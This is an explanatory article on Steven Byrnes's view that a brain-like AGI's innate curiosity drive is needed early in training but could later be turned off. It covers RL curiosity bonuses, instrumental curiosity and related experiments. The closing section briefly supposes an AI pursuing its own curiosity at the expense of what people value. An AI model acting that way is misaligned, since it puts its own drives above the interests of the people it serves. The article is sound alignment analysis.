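# Steven Byrnes on Turning Off an AGI's Curiosity Drive

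## What a curiosity drive is in a brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a research fellow at the nonprofit Astera. He works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can. Byrnes thinks an AGI built on the same principles as the human brain would need an innate curiosity drive early in its training, but that its programmers "can probably turn it off eventually".

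Byrnes offers this claim about a hypothetical AGI as a passing opinion, in only a paragraph or two of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026), the third post in a fifteen-part online series. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), which announces the latest revision, sets aside large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a profoundly different class of algorithm because their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation. A brain-like AGI would rely on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns to act in ways that gain more reward, so a great deal would depend on what its programmers choose to reward.

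### The two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch. Those that do form the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters begin at random values, so its early outputs are useless (perhaps they make the animal twitch), but they gradually become helpful with experience.

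The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome fixes most of what it does. It raises goosebumps in the cold. In mice, it apparently contains a circuit that detects birds overhead, wired directly to another that makes the mouse run. It also trains the Learning Subsystem, chiefly by sending it reward. In an example that Byrnes admits is oversimplified, a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so broadly similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. Similarly, one machine learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and data it gets.

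Signals also run the other way. In Byrnes's fuller account, the Learning Subsystem produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some candy. Trained predictors reduce the thought to a standard set of forecasts, such as whether a sweet taste is coming. The Steering Subsystem combines these forecasts with its own information about things like pain and hunger, then sends back a signal that marks the thought as good or bad. A good thought persists and can control behavior, while a bad one is replaced by another thought. The brain needs the forecasts because the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent soy sauce, for example.

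Neuroscientists have not settled on this picture. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls it a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

### Innate drives, explicit goals and three categories

Byrnes uses "innate drive" (some of the literature says "primary reward") to mean a component of the reward function, the rule that determines how much reward the Learning Subsystem receives. Hunger is an innate drive, whereas wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal, because nothing in the Steering Subsystem represents debt. The Learning Subsystem forms that goal from what the person has learned about money and from the innate drives that make some outcomes feel good and others bad. The everyday word "curiosity" covers both kinds of motivation, but Byrnes's claim about turning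 off curiosity applies only to the innate drive.

Byrnes divides the ingredients of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever general intelligence requires. Byrnes lists three candidates, each with a question mark in the summary table: a curiosity drive, a drive to attend to things like people and language, and some involvement in setting up the Learning Subsystem's architecture. Byrnes is firmer about curiosity in the surrounding text, assuming that future AGI algorithms will need it "or else they just won't work", because it seems essential to good performance in machine learning and humans seem to have it too. But later in the same post Byrnes writes of Category A, "I don't really know what is in this set", so the list seems best described as an educated guess.

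Category B holds everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, including disgust, awe, hunger, pain, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness. Byrnes thinks intelligence can do without the usual social instincts, mainly because high-functioning sociopaths seem to lack some of them and can still understand science and carry out elaborate plans. Category C holds drives that no human or animal has, such as a reward for raising a company's bank balance. A brain-like AGI would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, and programmers could put whatever they liked in it. Byrnes expects that by default they would fill it with drives from Categories A and C.

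A curiosity drive would therefore be some code in that slot. Byrnes leaves open how curiosity works in detail, but RL researchers have coded many versions, which give a concrete idea of what would be turned off.

### The curiosity bonus, step by step

In ordinary RL the reward comes from a task: points in a game, say, or reaching the exit of a maze. When such rewards are rare, an agent that starts by acting at random may never earn one, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers get around this by adding a second reward that the agent generates for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual form, which in words is:

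total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

The weight β sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) combined the two on Atari games, giving the task reward a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01, without tuning either number. In most of their experiments, they trained agents on curiosity alone.

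Their bonus was prediction error. One step of it goes like this:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as a video game screen, and chooses an action.
2. A second neural network, the predictor, guesses what the next screen will contain. It guesses a compressed description of the screen, because guessing every pixel worked badly.
3. The action takes effect and the real next screen arrives.
4. The program measures the squared distance between the guess and the real thing. That number is the bonus.
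5. The program adds the bonus to any task reward, and the RL algorithm adjusts the agent to favor actions that lead to more of the total.
6. The predictor trains on what just happened, so that its next guess in the same situation comes closer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 4 the first time an agent opens a certain door. At a β of 0.01, the agent gets a bonus of 0.04. After a few hundred openings the error has dropped to 0.1 and the bonus to 0.001, so the agent would get far more from a door it hasn't opened. The bonus fades because of step 6. As Burda and colleagues put it, "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". Their agents showed this effect in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. Losing the last life puts the bricks back in their starting pattern, which the predictor already predicts well, so a restart brings little bonus. The agents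 therefore learned to stay alive, even though they got no reward for scoring and no signal that a game had ended.

In these terms, turning the drive off means setting β to zero. This differs from letting the bonus fade, because a faded bonus can come back. When Hou and colleagues ran their own agent on Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus shrank as the agent explored the area it could reach, then spiked when it got into a new region. With β at zero, that spike would not have affected the reward. The change is technically trivial, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already treats the weight as something a programmer can reduce during training. Knowing when to make the change is harder. Byrnes describes an AGI that is "generally knowledgeable about the world and itself" and able to get things done, but he gives no schedule and no test for when an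 AGI has reached that point.

Setting β to zero would also leave most of the curiosity mechanism running. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four ingredients in the traditional computational accounts of curiosity: a predictor that can learn, continual updating of that predictor, a reward that depends on the system's improvement, and a choice of actions that takes this reward into account. Setting β to zero would remove only the reward and its influence on action. The predictor would still learn from whatever the agent encountered.

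The same separation roughly applies to Byrnes's two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem makes predictions about the world and the Steering Subsystem issues reward, so a prediction-error drive would need a signal from the first to the second. When a reader raised this, Byrnes agreed that signals from the learned part of the brain feed into the reward calculation, and added that it is a little arbitrary which side the connecting circuit is assigned to. Turning off the drive would presumably mean that the Steering Subsystem stopped issuing reward in response to that signal.

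### The noisy TV

A prediction-error bonus fades only where the predictor can improve. If the maze contains a television that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button, training can't help the predictor guess the next picture. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the error is highest in front of the screen and never falls, so training pushes the agent toward watching television even though watching teaches it nothing useful. RL researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

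Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward for reaching the last one. Agents with only that reward never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and a button to change the channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough.

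*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the method, the problem and the first remedy to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The remedy is to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself, since static on a screen produces no such fall. Hou and colleagues' version uses an extra network to estimate how large the error would have been before the predictor's latest update, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current error.

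The remedy works fairly well in small tests. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) used a grid of 900 cells, half of them learnable and half showing new random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent with Schmidhuber's original bonus still had an average error of 7.1 on the learnable half, about the same as the error due to chance alone on the random half. An agent with the 1991 remedy had an average error of 2.9. Hou and colleagues used a simulated car that had to explore a hilly track. One prediction-error method covered 91% of the possible states without noise, but only 13% once the agent could trigger random readings. Their own agent's coverage fell from 77% to 67%. It held up best under noise, but four of its six rivals explored more without noise.

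### Clouds, Rule 110 and the drive to attend to people

Byrnes has a different worry about curiosity. With nothing else to direct it, a curious AGI might find deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds while ignoring people and technology, or "spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head". Rule 110 is a tiny program that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells, setting each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. It involves no randomness, yet it can generate endlessly complex patterns. Rewarding progress does not obviously solve this problem, because a system studying Rule 110 could keep making real progress, and collecting a bonus for it, without learning anything its designers cared about.

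So Byrnes suggests a second early drive, to pay attention to certain things in the environment, such as human activities, human language or technology. Studies of newborns and other evidence suggest that the human brainstem has a mechanism that forces attention onto faces and the sounds of speech. Byrnes thinks the speech part would be easy to build, because the Steering Subsystem would only need a classifier that can tell with reasonable accuracy whether a sound is human language, without understanding what is said.

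Byrnes is less sure that an AGI needs the attention drive than that it needs curiosity ("I don't know for sure that this is necessary"). The evidence from newborns leaves room for doubt, since a brain mechanism can speed up learning without being essential to it. In an online exchange with Byrnes, a commenter argued that infants hear people talking for much of the day, so any competent learning system would come to model speech from exposure alone. The same could hold for an AGI if its programmers chose its surroundings carefully. That might keep the AGI from studying clouds, but it would do less to keep it from studying Rule 110, which a system can run internally with no outside input. For that problem, the commenter relied on a different built-in motivation, a reward for gaining influence over the future state of the world. The two did not resolve the disagreement. If the attention drive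 is necessary, Byrnes thinks that it, like curiosity, "might only be necessary early in training".

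## Curiosity as an end and curiosity as a means

An AGI that lost its curiosity drive would still need to learn things, so Byrnes's claim depends on it having another reason to learn them. Byrnes points out that people already have such a reason. He has sometimes read a "mind-numbingly-boring book" because he badly wanted to do something and the book might help. Almost anything else would have been more interesting, so a curiosity drive would have favored putting the book down, but he kept reading for the sake of his goal. Seeking information because it helps to reach some other goal is called instrumental curiosity. Byrnes thinks an AI that was as beneficial to people as possible would explore and ponder for this kind of reason.

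### Three things called curiosity

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related argument in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). The short blog post responds to a mistake that Soares kept meeting among economists, longevity researchers and technologists. They reasoned that an AI would surely be curious in the way people are, because nothing can learn without curiosity. Soares thinks they conflate three things:

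- curiosity as something fun, which people value for its own sake
- curiosity as a drive, which evolution used to produce useful behavior
- curiosity as a set of behaviors that help in figuring out the world

Soares grants that a capable AI would need curious behavior. It would probably have to notice when something surprised it and keep its attention there until it had an explanation it could use. But an AI could do this because it had worked out that explanations are useful, without enjoying them. Soares therefore calls it invalid to infer from the need for this behavior that an AI would value curiosity for its own sake, and suspects that the conclusion is also false.

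Soares draws a parallel with survival, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot fetching coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid trucks. It can reject any plan that involves walking in front of one because it would be crushed and fail to deliver the coffee. An onlooker might not be able to tell this robot from one with a survival instinct. The two would behave differently if they could get the coffee delivered by destroying themselves, because only the robot with the instinct would have a reason not to.

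Soares's post supports one step in Byrnes's argument, that the useful behaviors don't require a curiosity drive. It leaves open whether a system that learned those behaviors with the help of such a drive would keep them after losing it. Soares also does not rule out that an AI will develop something vaguely like a human drive, and he proposes no drive for programmers to remove.

### What a piece of information is worth

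Decision theorists have a standard concept for describing information-seeking without curiosity, called the value of information. It is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker learns some fact first.

Suppose an AI has to choose a coating for solar cells. In this invented example, a known coating has a value of 10. A new one has a 0.3 probability of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average value is 6. Without further information, the known coating is the best choice.

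Now suppose a free test would reveal whether the new coating works. If it does, the AI uses it and gets 20. If it doesn't, the AI falls back on the known coating and gets 10. The expected payoff is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13, so the information is worth 3. It has value only because the result might change the AI's decision. If the known coating gave 25, the AI would choose it whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing.

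If the test costs 4, a purely instrumental agent and one with a curiosity bonus of 2 make different choices:

| | Purely instrumental agent | Agent with a curiosity bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the known coating | 10 | 10 |
| Run the test first | 13 − 4 = 9 | 13 − 4 + 2 = 11 |
| Choice | Skip the test | Run the test |

The curious agent gets a total reward of 11, but only 9 of that is payoff from solar cells, so it loses 1 in expected payoff. The bonus has changed the problem the agent is solving, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes of such bonuses in general. Often the change doesn't affect what the agent does, though. Both agents run any test that costs less than 3 and skip any that costs more than 5, so their behavior reveals their different motives only when a test costs between 3 and 5.

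A bonus can also draw an agent away from useful information, as curiosity would have drawn Byrnes away from the boring book. Suppose the test now costs 2 but is so routine that it earns no bonus. The agent has time for either the test or a puzzle, which is free and earns the bonus of 2 but is otherwise useless. The test brings 13 − 2 = 11, while using the known coating and doing the puzzle brings 10 + 2 = 12. The curious agent therefore does the puzzle and again loses 1 in expected payoff.

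Some machine learning researchers aim for instrumental curiosity. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes an agent that should gather only the information a task requires, because over-exploring is inefficient. Others would not call this curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes a test in which an agent chooses between two actions of similar value for the task. A curious agent prefers the more informative action, and loses that preference when its intrinsic reward is turned off. A purely instrumental agent would presumably fail, because its estimate of each action's value already includes what the information is worth to the task.

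This dispute is partly about a word, but it also involves a real difficulty. The value of information depends on a goal, and the paper also covers open-ended research, in which an agent has to decide for itself what is worth understanding. An AI that wants better solar cells can estimate the value of a test, but it is much less clear how it would estimate the value of a question in pure mathematics that might matter to solar cells in fifty years, or never.

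The calculation also depends on good estimates. If the new coating has a 0.3 chance of working but the agent puts it at 0.1, the agent will value the test at 1 and refuse to pay 2 for it, even though the test is worth 3. With a curiosity bonus of 2, the same agent would have run the test, for an expected net gain of 1. So a crude bonus can do better than a careful calculation based on bad estimates.

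### The odd patch of dirt

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute Soares leads, discuss a version of this problem in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue against the hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would inevitably acquire humanlike emotions and therefore treat people well. Whether a curious AI would spare humanity is a separate question. The argument that it would acquire curiosity is that an AI with no interest in discovery would miss crucial facts, so a smart one would give itself that interest. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma, because an AI that took no delight in discovery could still investigate whenever it judged the information valuable enough.

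They then raise an objection to their own view. In their example, someone notices an odd patch of dirt and has no reason to think it important, but pokes at it out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. Nobody could have foreseen the benefit, so it seems that nobody could have justified the poking by calculation.

They reply that human hunches about what to investigate are not arbitrary. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes people very curious, and a discolored patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody is curious about finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution shaped these reactions over a huge number of cases in which investigating was or wasn't useful. A mind without the instinct could study such cases and form a general concept of information that proves valuable for non-obvious reasons. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating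 squawking and investigating discolored ground only when that takes little effort, and revise the policy as results come in. The agent would need to know only roughly how often investigating similar oddities has been useful, not the odds for a particular patch.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such a policy could improve on human curiosity, which is much older than science. For a long time people found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematical one. Byrnes's book poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A mind that already had the policy would also see no reason to add a pleasant feeling to it. People open car doors to get in and go somewhere. A pill that made opening car doors delightful would not help anyone buy groceries, and someone who got hooked might stand there opening and closing the door. Similarly,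 a chess player protects pawns when doing so helps to win, and would probably play worse if sentimentally attached to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also come close to Byrnes's claim when they suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation if it got the chance, though in Byrnes's account the programmers make the change. They consider pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one. In a footnote, they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts about information. This caveat matters for Byrnes because he expects programmers to reward exploration early on.

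### Do agents learn to investigate?

The reply about the patch of dirt depends on the assumption that a mind can learn from experience when speculative investigation is useful. A beginner has no such experience, so can't make the calculation. If minds can learn this, agents trained only on task reward should learn to explore wherever exploring has been useful.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, using a small language model and a simulated slot machine. The machine had three levers, each with its own hidden chance of paying out, and these chances changed every 30 rounds on average. The model got no bonus for trying unfamiliar levers. It scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, scored 0.61.

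The advantage disappeared when the agent had no later use for what it learned. With new chances every round, the score fell to 0.04, about the same as random play. It also fell to about zero when the agent could remember only a tiny amount of text. We would expect this from the value of information, since an agent gains nothing from a discovery it can't reuse or remember. A commenter on Soares's post had listed similar conditions in 2023, including memory and an environment with enough novelty, but not too much.

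Two details weaken the result as support for Yudkowsky and Soares. The agent learned from recordings of random play, so it never had to find informative experiences for itself. It also still explored the levers when training gave no weight to later rounds, so it can't have been exploring for the sake of future reward. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that its estimates vary in a random-looking way that happens to resemble Thompson sampling. But in a harder task, finding a way across a grid with holes in it, giving weight to later rounds raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

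*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an agent that gives up reward for information. The researchers gave a language model up to three attempts at each task and had it write notes on what went wrong after a failure. Training credited each attempt with part of the reward from later ones. At Minesweeper, a game of deducing where hidden mines lie, the model won 44% of the time on its first attempt, against 52% for the best model with ordinary RL training. Within three attempts it won 74% of the time, against 55%. It seems to have given up some early wins for knowledge it could use later. The model also did better on two types of household task left out of training, succeeding 81% of the time against 58% on one and 50% against 36% on the other. But these were similar to the training tasks, so they don't test whether the model would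 investigate something truly unexpected.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested a situation much like the patch-of-dirt example, except that the solutions were in plain sight. They put complete solutions into the environments where language-model agents were working, then recorded whether the agents came across them and whether they looked any further. In one set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw on a help page that a certain command would return the full solution in 97.5% of runs, but used the command in only 0.5%. On command-line tasks, three models came across a file containing the solution in about 80% of runs, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

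These agents could have looked at the planted solutions with almost no effort. Engländer and colleagues had another model check the agents' reasoning, and it found that agents that passed over a solution had not mentioned it at all, which suggests they were not declining to cheat. Ignoring surprises also seems to hurt ordinary work, because the prompt that most increased investigation on the command-line tasks also produced the best scores when no solution was planted.

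The three models are well behind today's best, and there is some reason to expect stronger ones to do better. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned longer, it used the solution in 37% of command-line runs, up from 11%. But more reasoning made almost no difference on the everyday tasks, and three attempts to train the habit into a model failed.

Engländer and colleagues suspect the training examples are at fault, because the environment almost always returns what the agent expects and so never rewards it for noticing anything else. If they are right, their result fits with the slot-machine experiment, and agents learn to investigate when training rewards investigation but may not otherwise. The reply to the patch of dirt then holds only for a mind with the right kind of experience, and general competence may not be enough. All three experiments used language models, so they are only indirect evidence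 about a brain-like AGI.

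## Why the drive might be needed early and not later

Byrnes calls the need for a curiosity drive "a bootstrapping issue". He thinks that a capable AGI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, probably doesn't need to feel curious. It may still look for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned that doing so tends to lead to better solar cells. Curiosity would then be a rule of thumb that the AGI had learned about its own thinking. An AGI at the start of training has no experience from which to learn such a rule, so Byrnes thinks the Steering Subsystem has to guide it.

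Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A learner that knows nothing can't see that information is useful, so programmers have to reward it for seeking information.
2. By the time an AGI is capable, it has learned that seeking information works.
3. It will therefore go on seeking information after the programmers remove the reward.

Byrnes is more confident that the drive is needed early in training than that it can be turned off later. He thinks "we really need" it early on, but says only that programmers can "probably" turn it off later. Elsewhere he calls it "plausible" that an AI would lose no capability as a result, and in another exchange he asks whether the drive could "fade out" once the AGI is smart and self-aware enough.

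### Does a beginner need the reward?

Byrnes cites animals as well as the record of curiosity bonuses in machine learning. He thinks even animals much simpler than humans have an innate curiosity drive. If programmers searched blindly over reward functions, as evolution did, he would strongly expect the result to include curiosity. But he expects them to write the drive in by hand instead, because they will find that their systems need it.

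An unnamed commenter on Soares's *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes much the same point. The commenter grants that a superintelligence could produce curious behavior through planning, but asks, "how do you get there?" The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless people make a considerable effort to avoid it, because such a drive lets a system improve its abilities through free play.

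Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, doubts that AIs need the drive even at the start. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which first appeared as a comment on the same post, compares kittens with robot cats. A kitten has to practice pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, and the genome can't hold everything the adult has learned. The makers of robot cats could copy a trained network into each new body, and it would adjust within minutes, while a kitten needs more than half a year to become a competent adult. Gwern thinks curiosity, like play, is useful under the particular conditions animals live in. If so, curiosity in animals is weak evidence that an AGI would need it.

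Gwern suggests several substitutes for a curiosity drive. A network could learn from videos of people, which show so many foolish actions that it might not have to try them itself. It could train in simulations that vary from one run to the next, or a large fleet of robots could pool their experience. Even simple randomness might be enough, as in epsilon-greedy, where an agent usually takes the action it rates best but occasionally picks one at random. Or each robot could commit to a single hypothesis about the world and act on it until it succeeds or is destroyed, while the rest of the fleet learns from the outcome. Gwern compares these robots to "zealous closed-minded fanatics". The fleet would explore well even though none of the robots would be curious.

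Copying a trained network doesn't really conflict with Byrnes's claim, because somebody has to train the first one. Pooling random exploration across many robots is a more direct challenge, but it works badly when a reward depends on a long series of correct choices. Suppose, to simplify, that a game gives a reward only after 100 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A random player would succeed about once in 2^100 tries, or once in a million trillion trillion, so even a million robots would hardly help. Real games are easier because many routes can lead to a reward, but some are still too hard for random play.

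The best-known example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, where even a perfect player may take hundreds of steps between rewards. Before *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), the best methods without outside help found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. In that paper, Burda, Edwards and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. A fixed network turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict the list. The bonus was the second network's prediction error, which was generally larger on unfamiliar screens. Their best agent often found 22 rooms.

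But Burda and colleagues note that other researchers had already done well on the game without relying on curiosity, by giving their agents expert demonstrations, much as Gwern suggests.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), suggests that the need for a bonus is narrower still. They added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and trained it for 200 million frames on each game. In Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and one type reached 5,000. But on five of six games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and all the methods fell well short of human players. On easier games, the bonuses typically lowered the score. Researchers had labeled games as hard because an older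 algorithm failed at them when it explored at random. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that better learning algorithms, rather than the bonuses, explain much of the later progress.

These historical results on small games suggest that a bonus matters most where random behavior almost never leads to a reward, though they don't show what current agents need. An AGI that had to learn about the whole world from scratch would presumably face that problem far more often than an agent playing Atari. So Byrnes's claim about beginners seems reasonable for an AGI that trains with no human examples, but it is weaker if the AGI can learn from people first.

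A newer comparison, *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026) from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, follows robots through 60,000 rounds of training on instructions such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Robots with a reward for curiosity learned significantly faster than those without one. The difference was especially large on tasks like pushing, where the robot has to identify the right object, move to it and push it in the correct direction. This is evidence that curiosity helps early in training, but slower learning is a much smaller problem than the outright failure Byrnes expects.

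### Starting from a trained model

A reader of Byrnes's asked whether programmers could skip the helpless stage by putting an already trained model at the center of the Learning Subsystem. The reader imagined a language model playing a text-based game, with a Steering Subsystem that pointed to concepts the model already had. Such an agent might have goals from the start, so programmers wouldn't need to reward it for curiosity. The reader was unsure whether this would still count as brain-like.

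Byrnes wasn't sure he had understood the question, but he replied that his own version of the idea was a plan he had published in 2023. He summarizes the plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Programmers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained AGI and directly turn it into a very strong desire.

This doesn't answer the question about curiosity, because the plan needs an AGI that already understands the world, and Byrnes is vague about how it would reach that point. He suggests that programmers train it as if capability were their only goal, which on his view would presumably include giving it a curiosity drive. The reader's proposal avoids the need for the drive by dropping the assumption that the learner starts out knowing nothing. Byrnes could accept that such a system might do without the drive and still hold that a brain-like AGI couldn't.

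Rentschler and Roberts also started from a trained model, a version of Llama, so their slot-machine agent had two of Gwern's substitutes, human data from Llama's training and randomness from recordings of random play. Its success supports Gwern's view on small problems, but it is weak evidence about a learner that starts from nothing.

Byrnes mentions that the first stage of a brain-like AGI's training could perhaps be passive, which would bring it closer to the reader's proposal. The AGI would only learn to predict what it was shown, and it wouldn't need a reward to do that. But in Byrnes's account, reward also affects which thoughts persist. An AGI with no drives at all might learn to predict many videos without ever having a reason to think a problem through.

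### The queen and the fire hose

In a 2023 discussion, the commenter MiguelDev objected to removing the drive even from a capable AI. MiguelDev imagined an AI that has to save someone from a burning house, and argued that it should be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes answered that it could consider every option because it wanted the person to live and knew that doing so would help. MiguelDev replied that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might not update its decisions and might realize too late that there had been a fire hose nearby or that the floor had been getting hot.

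Byrnes responded that an AI could learn to keep updating its decisions, just as a chess program can learn to protect its queen without an innate drive to do so. The program can learn this from experience, or by thinking through what would happen if it lost the queen. Someone might object that situations change, so the program won't always be motivated enough, but Byrnes thinks it obviously doesn't need the drive, because AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays well without one. If people could see that an AI wasn't updating its decisions enough, a sufficiently smart and self-aware AI would see this too, and could correct for it.

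MiguelDev found the explanation helpful but still thought researchers would have to find out how curiosity works.

The analogy shows that an agent can learn to care about something important without a separate drive for it. But chess makes this unusually easy, because both players see the whole board and every game has a result. If AlphaZero gave up its queen for nothing, it would usually lose, and training would make that mistake less likely.

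An agent that fails to look for information often gets no such correction. If the AI in the burning house never looks behind a door, it may fail to save the person and never learn that there was a hose behind it. The solar-cell inventor could miss something important and still produce a decent solar cell, so nothing would seem to have gone wrong. Byrnes's reply covers only mistakes that people or the AI can notice.

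AlphaZero learned to protect its queen without a drive to do so, but it had built-in help with exploration. Its designers added random noise to its choice of moves during training so that it would try some moves it would otherwise have neglected.

An agent could wrongly give up on looking for information. As an invented example, suppose that investigating an oddity takes the solar-cell inventor 1 unit of effort, and that one oddity in a hundred leads to a discovery worth 200 units. The average investigation then returns 2 units for 1 unit of effort, so it is worth doing. But after 60 investigations there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that the inventor has discovered nothing. An inventor with no discoveries that judges only by its own record will decide that oddities are a waste of effort and stop investigating them, so it will get no more evidence that could change its mind. A curiosity bonus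 of slightly more than 1 unit per investigation would have kept it going.

A capable AGI would have other ways to avoid this mistake. It could look at the history of science as well as its own record, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their reply about the patch of dirt. It could also pool its experience with copies of itself. A thousand copies that each investigated 60 oddities would make about 600 discoveries in total, so it would be clear that investigating was worthwhile. Gwern suggests that an AI might never need the drive because it could pool experience this way, but pooled experience would also make the drive easier to remove later.

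This partly answers MiguelDev, provided the AI uses such evidence. The language-model agents that Engländer and colleagues tested often ignored useful information in front of them.

### When the reward stops

Byrnes's later writing clarifies what might happen inside an AGI after programmers turn off the drive. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning algorithms that run all the time. One learns facts about the world, and the other uses reward to update desires. If someone tries a new activity and enjoys it, the second algorithm makes them want to do it again. It can also remove desires, as when people with depression no longer enjoy things and stop wanting to do them.

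An AGI that spends its early training with a curiosity drive might come to like investigating surprises. Part of that liking would come from the curiosity reward, and would presumably fade with further experience once the reward stopped. Another part could come from the AGI's other goals. Byrnes thinks the brain passes some of a goal's value back to whatever helps achieve it, so someone who finds to-do lists useful comes to feel good about keeping one. Similarly, an AGI could come to value investigation because it leads to better solar cells, and this part of the liking could last as long as investigation helped.

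If this is right, an AGI that lost the drive too early might stop investigating before it had learned why investigation was useful. Lowering the reward gradually would be safer than removing it all at once, because programmers could restore some of it if they saw performance drop. Byrnes's suggestion that the drive might "fade out" would fit this approach, though he doesn't develop the idea.

The AGI might also rely on planning, and investigate only when it had worked out that doing so would help. Byrnes thinks an all-knowing agent could do everything this way, but that real agents probably have to store some useful steps as habits. He is unsure how much agents rely on planning compared with habits. The more an AGI relies on planning, the less losing the curiosity reward should matter.

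To test this directly, researchers could train an agent with a curiosity bonus until it was capable, set β to zero, and then give it new problems that required it to look for information. They could compare it with an agent that kept the bonus. None of the experiments described here did this, but a few provide indirect evidence.

In one test, Burda and colleagues trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the novelty bonus and no reward from the game. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored points, because reaching new rooms required actions like collecting keys. But their scores were not consistently high, since they had no reason to repeat these actions once the novelty wore off. With the game's own reward included, useful behavior seemed to last better. This fits the idea that a habit learned through curiosity needs some other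 reward to last.

Programmers already reduce one kind of exploration during training. In the experiments by Ali Taïga and colleagues, epsilon-greedy agents began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to 1% over the first million frames. This is a precedent for giving an agent more help with exploration at the start. Byrnes has a somewhat different case in mind, because an Atari agent can do well by repeating what it has learned, while an inventor has to keep finding things out.

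*MetaCURE* (2020) is mild evidence against Byrnes. It concerns agents that practice on many related tasks so that they can adapt quickly to a new one. An earlier method trained exploration using only the tasks' own objective, and according to *MetaCURE* it was not generally effective when rewards were rare. The newer method therefore adds a reward for gaining information about the current task. More recent work is more encouraging for Byrnes. Jiang and colleagues' Minesweeper model learned to explore without a curiosity bonus, but it never had a curiosity drive, so the work did not test turning one off.

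The agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained had no such drive either. In their grid task, some agents happened to find the goal early and then stopped exploring, even though the task gave a higher reward for reaching a goal in fewer steps. Others never found the goal, and some wasted many moves walking into walls. Memory mattered here, as it had with the slot machine. When the researchers cut it to a quarter of its original length, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.12. The failures may therefore have come more from a small model's limits than from a lack of curiosity, but an AGI that settled for its first decent solar cell would fail in a similar way.

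## What removing the drive would do for safety

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive "hurts alignment", meaning it makes an AI less likely to try to do what people want. An AI with the drive might satisfy its own curiosity at the expense of things people value.

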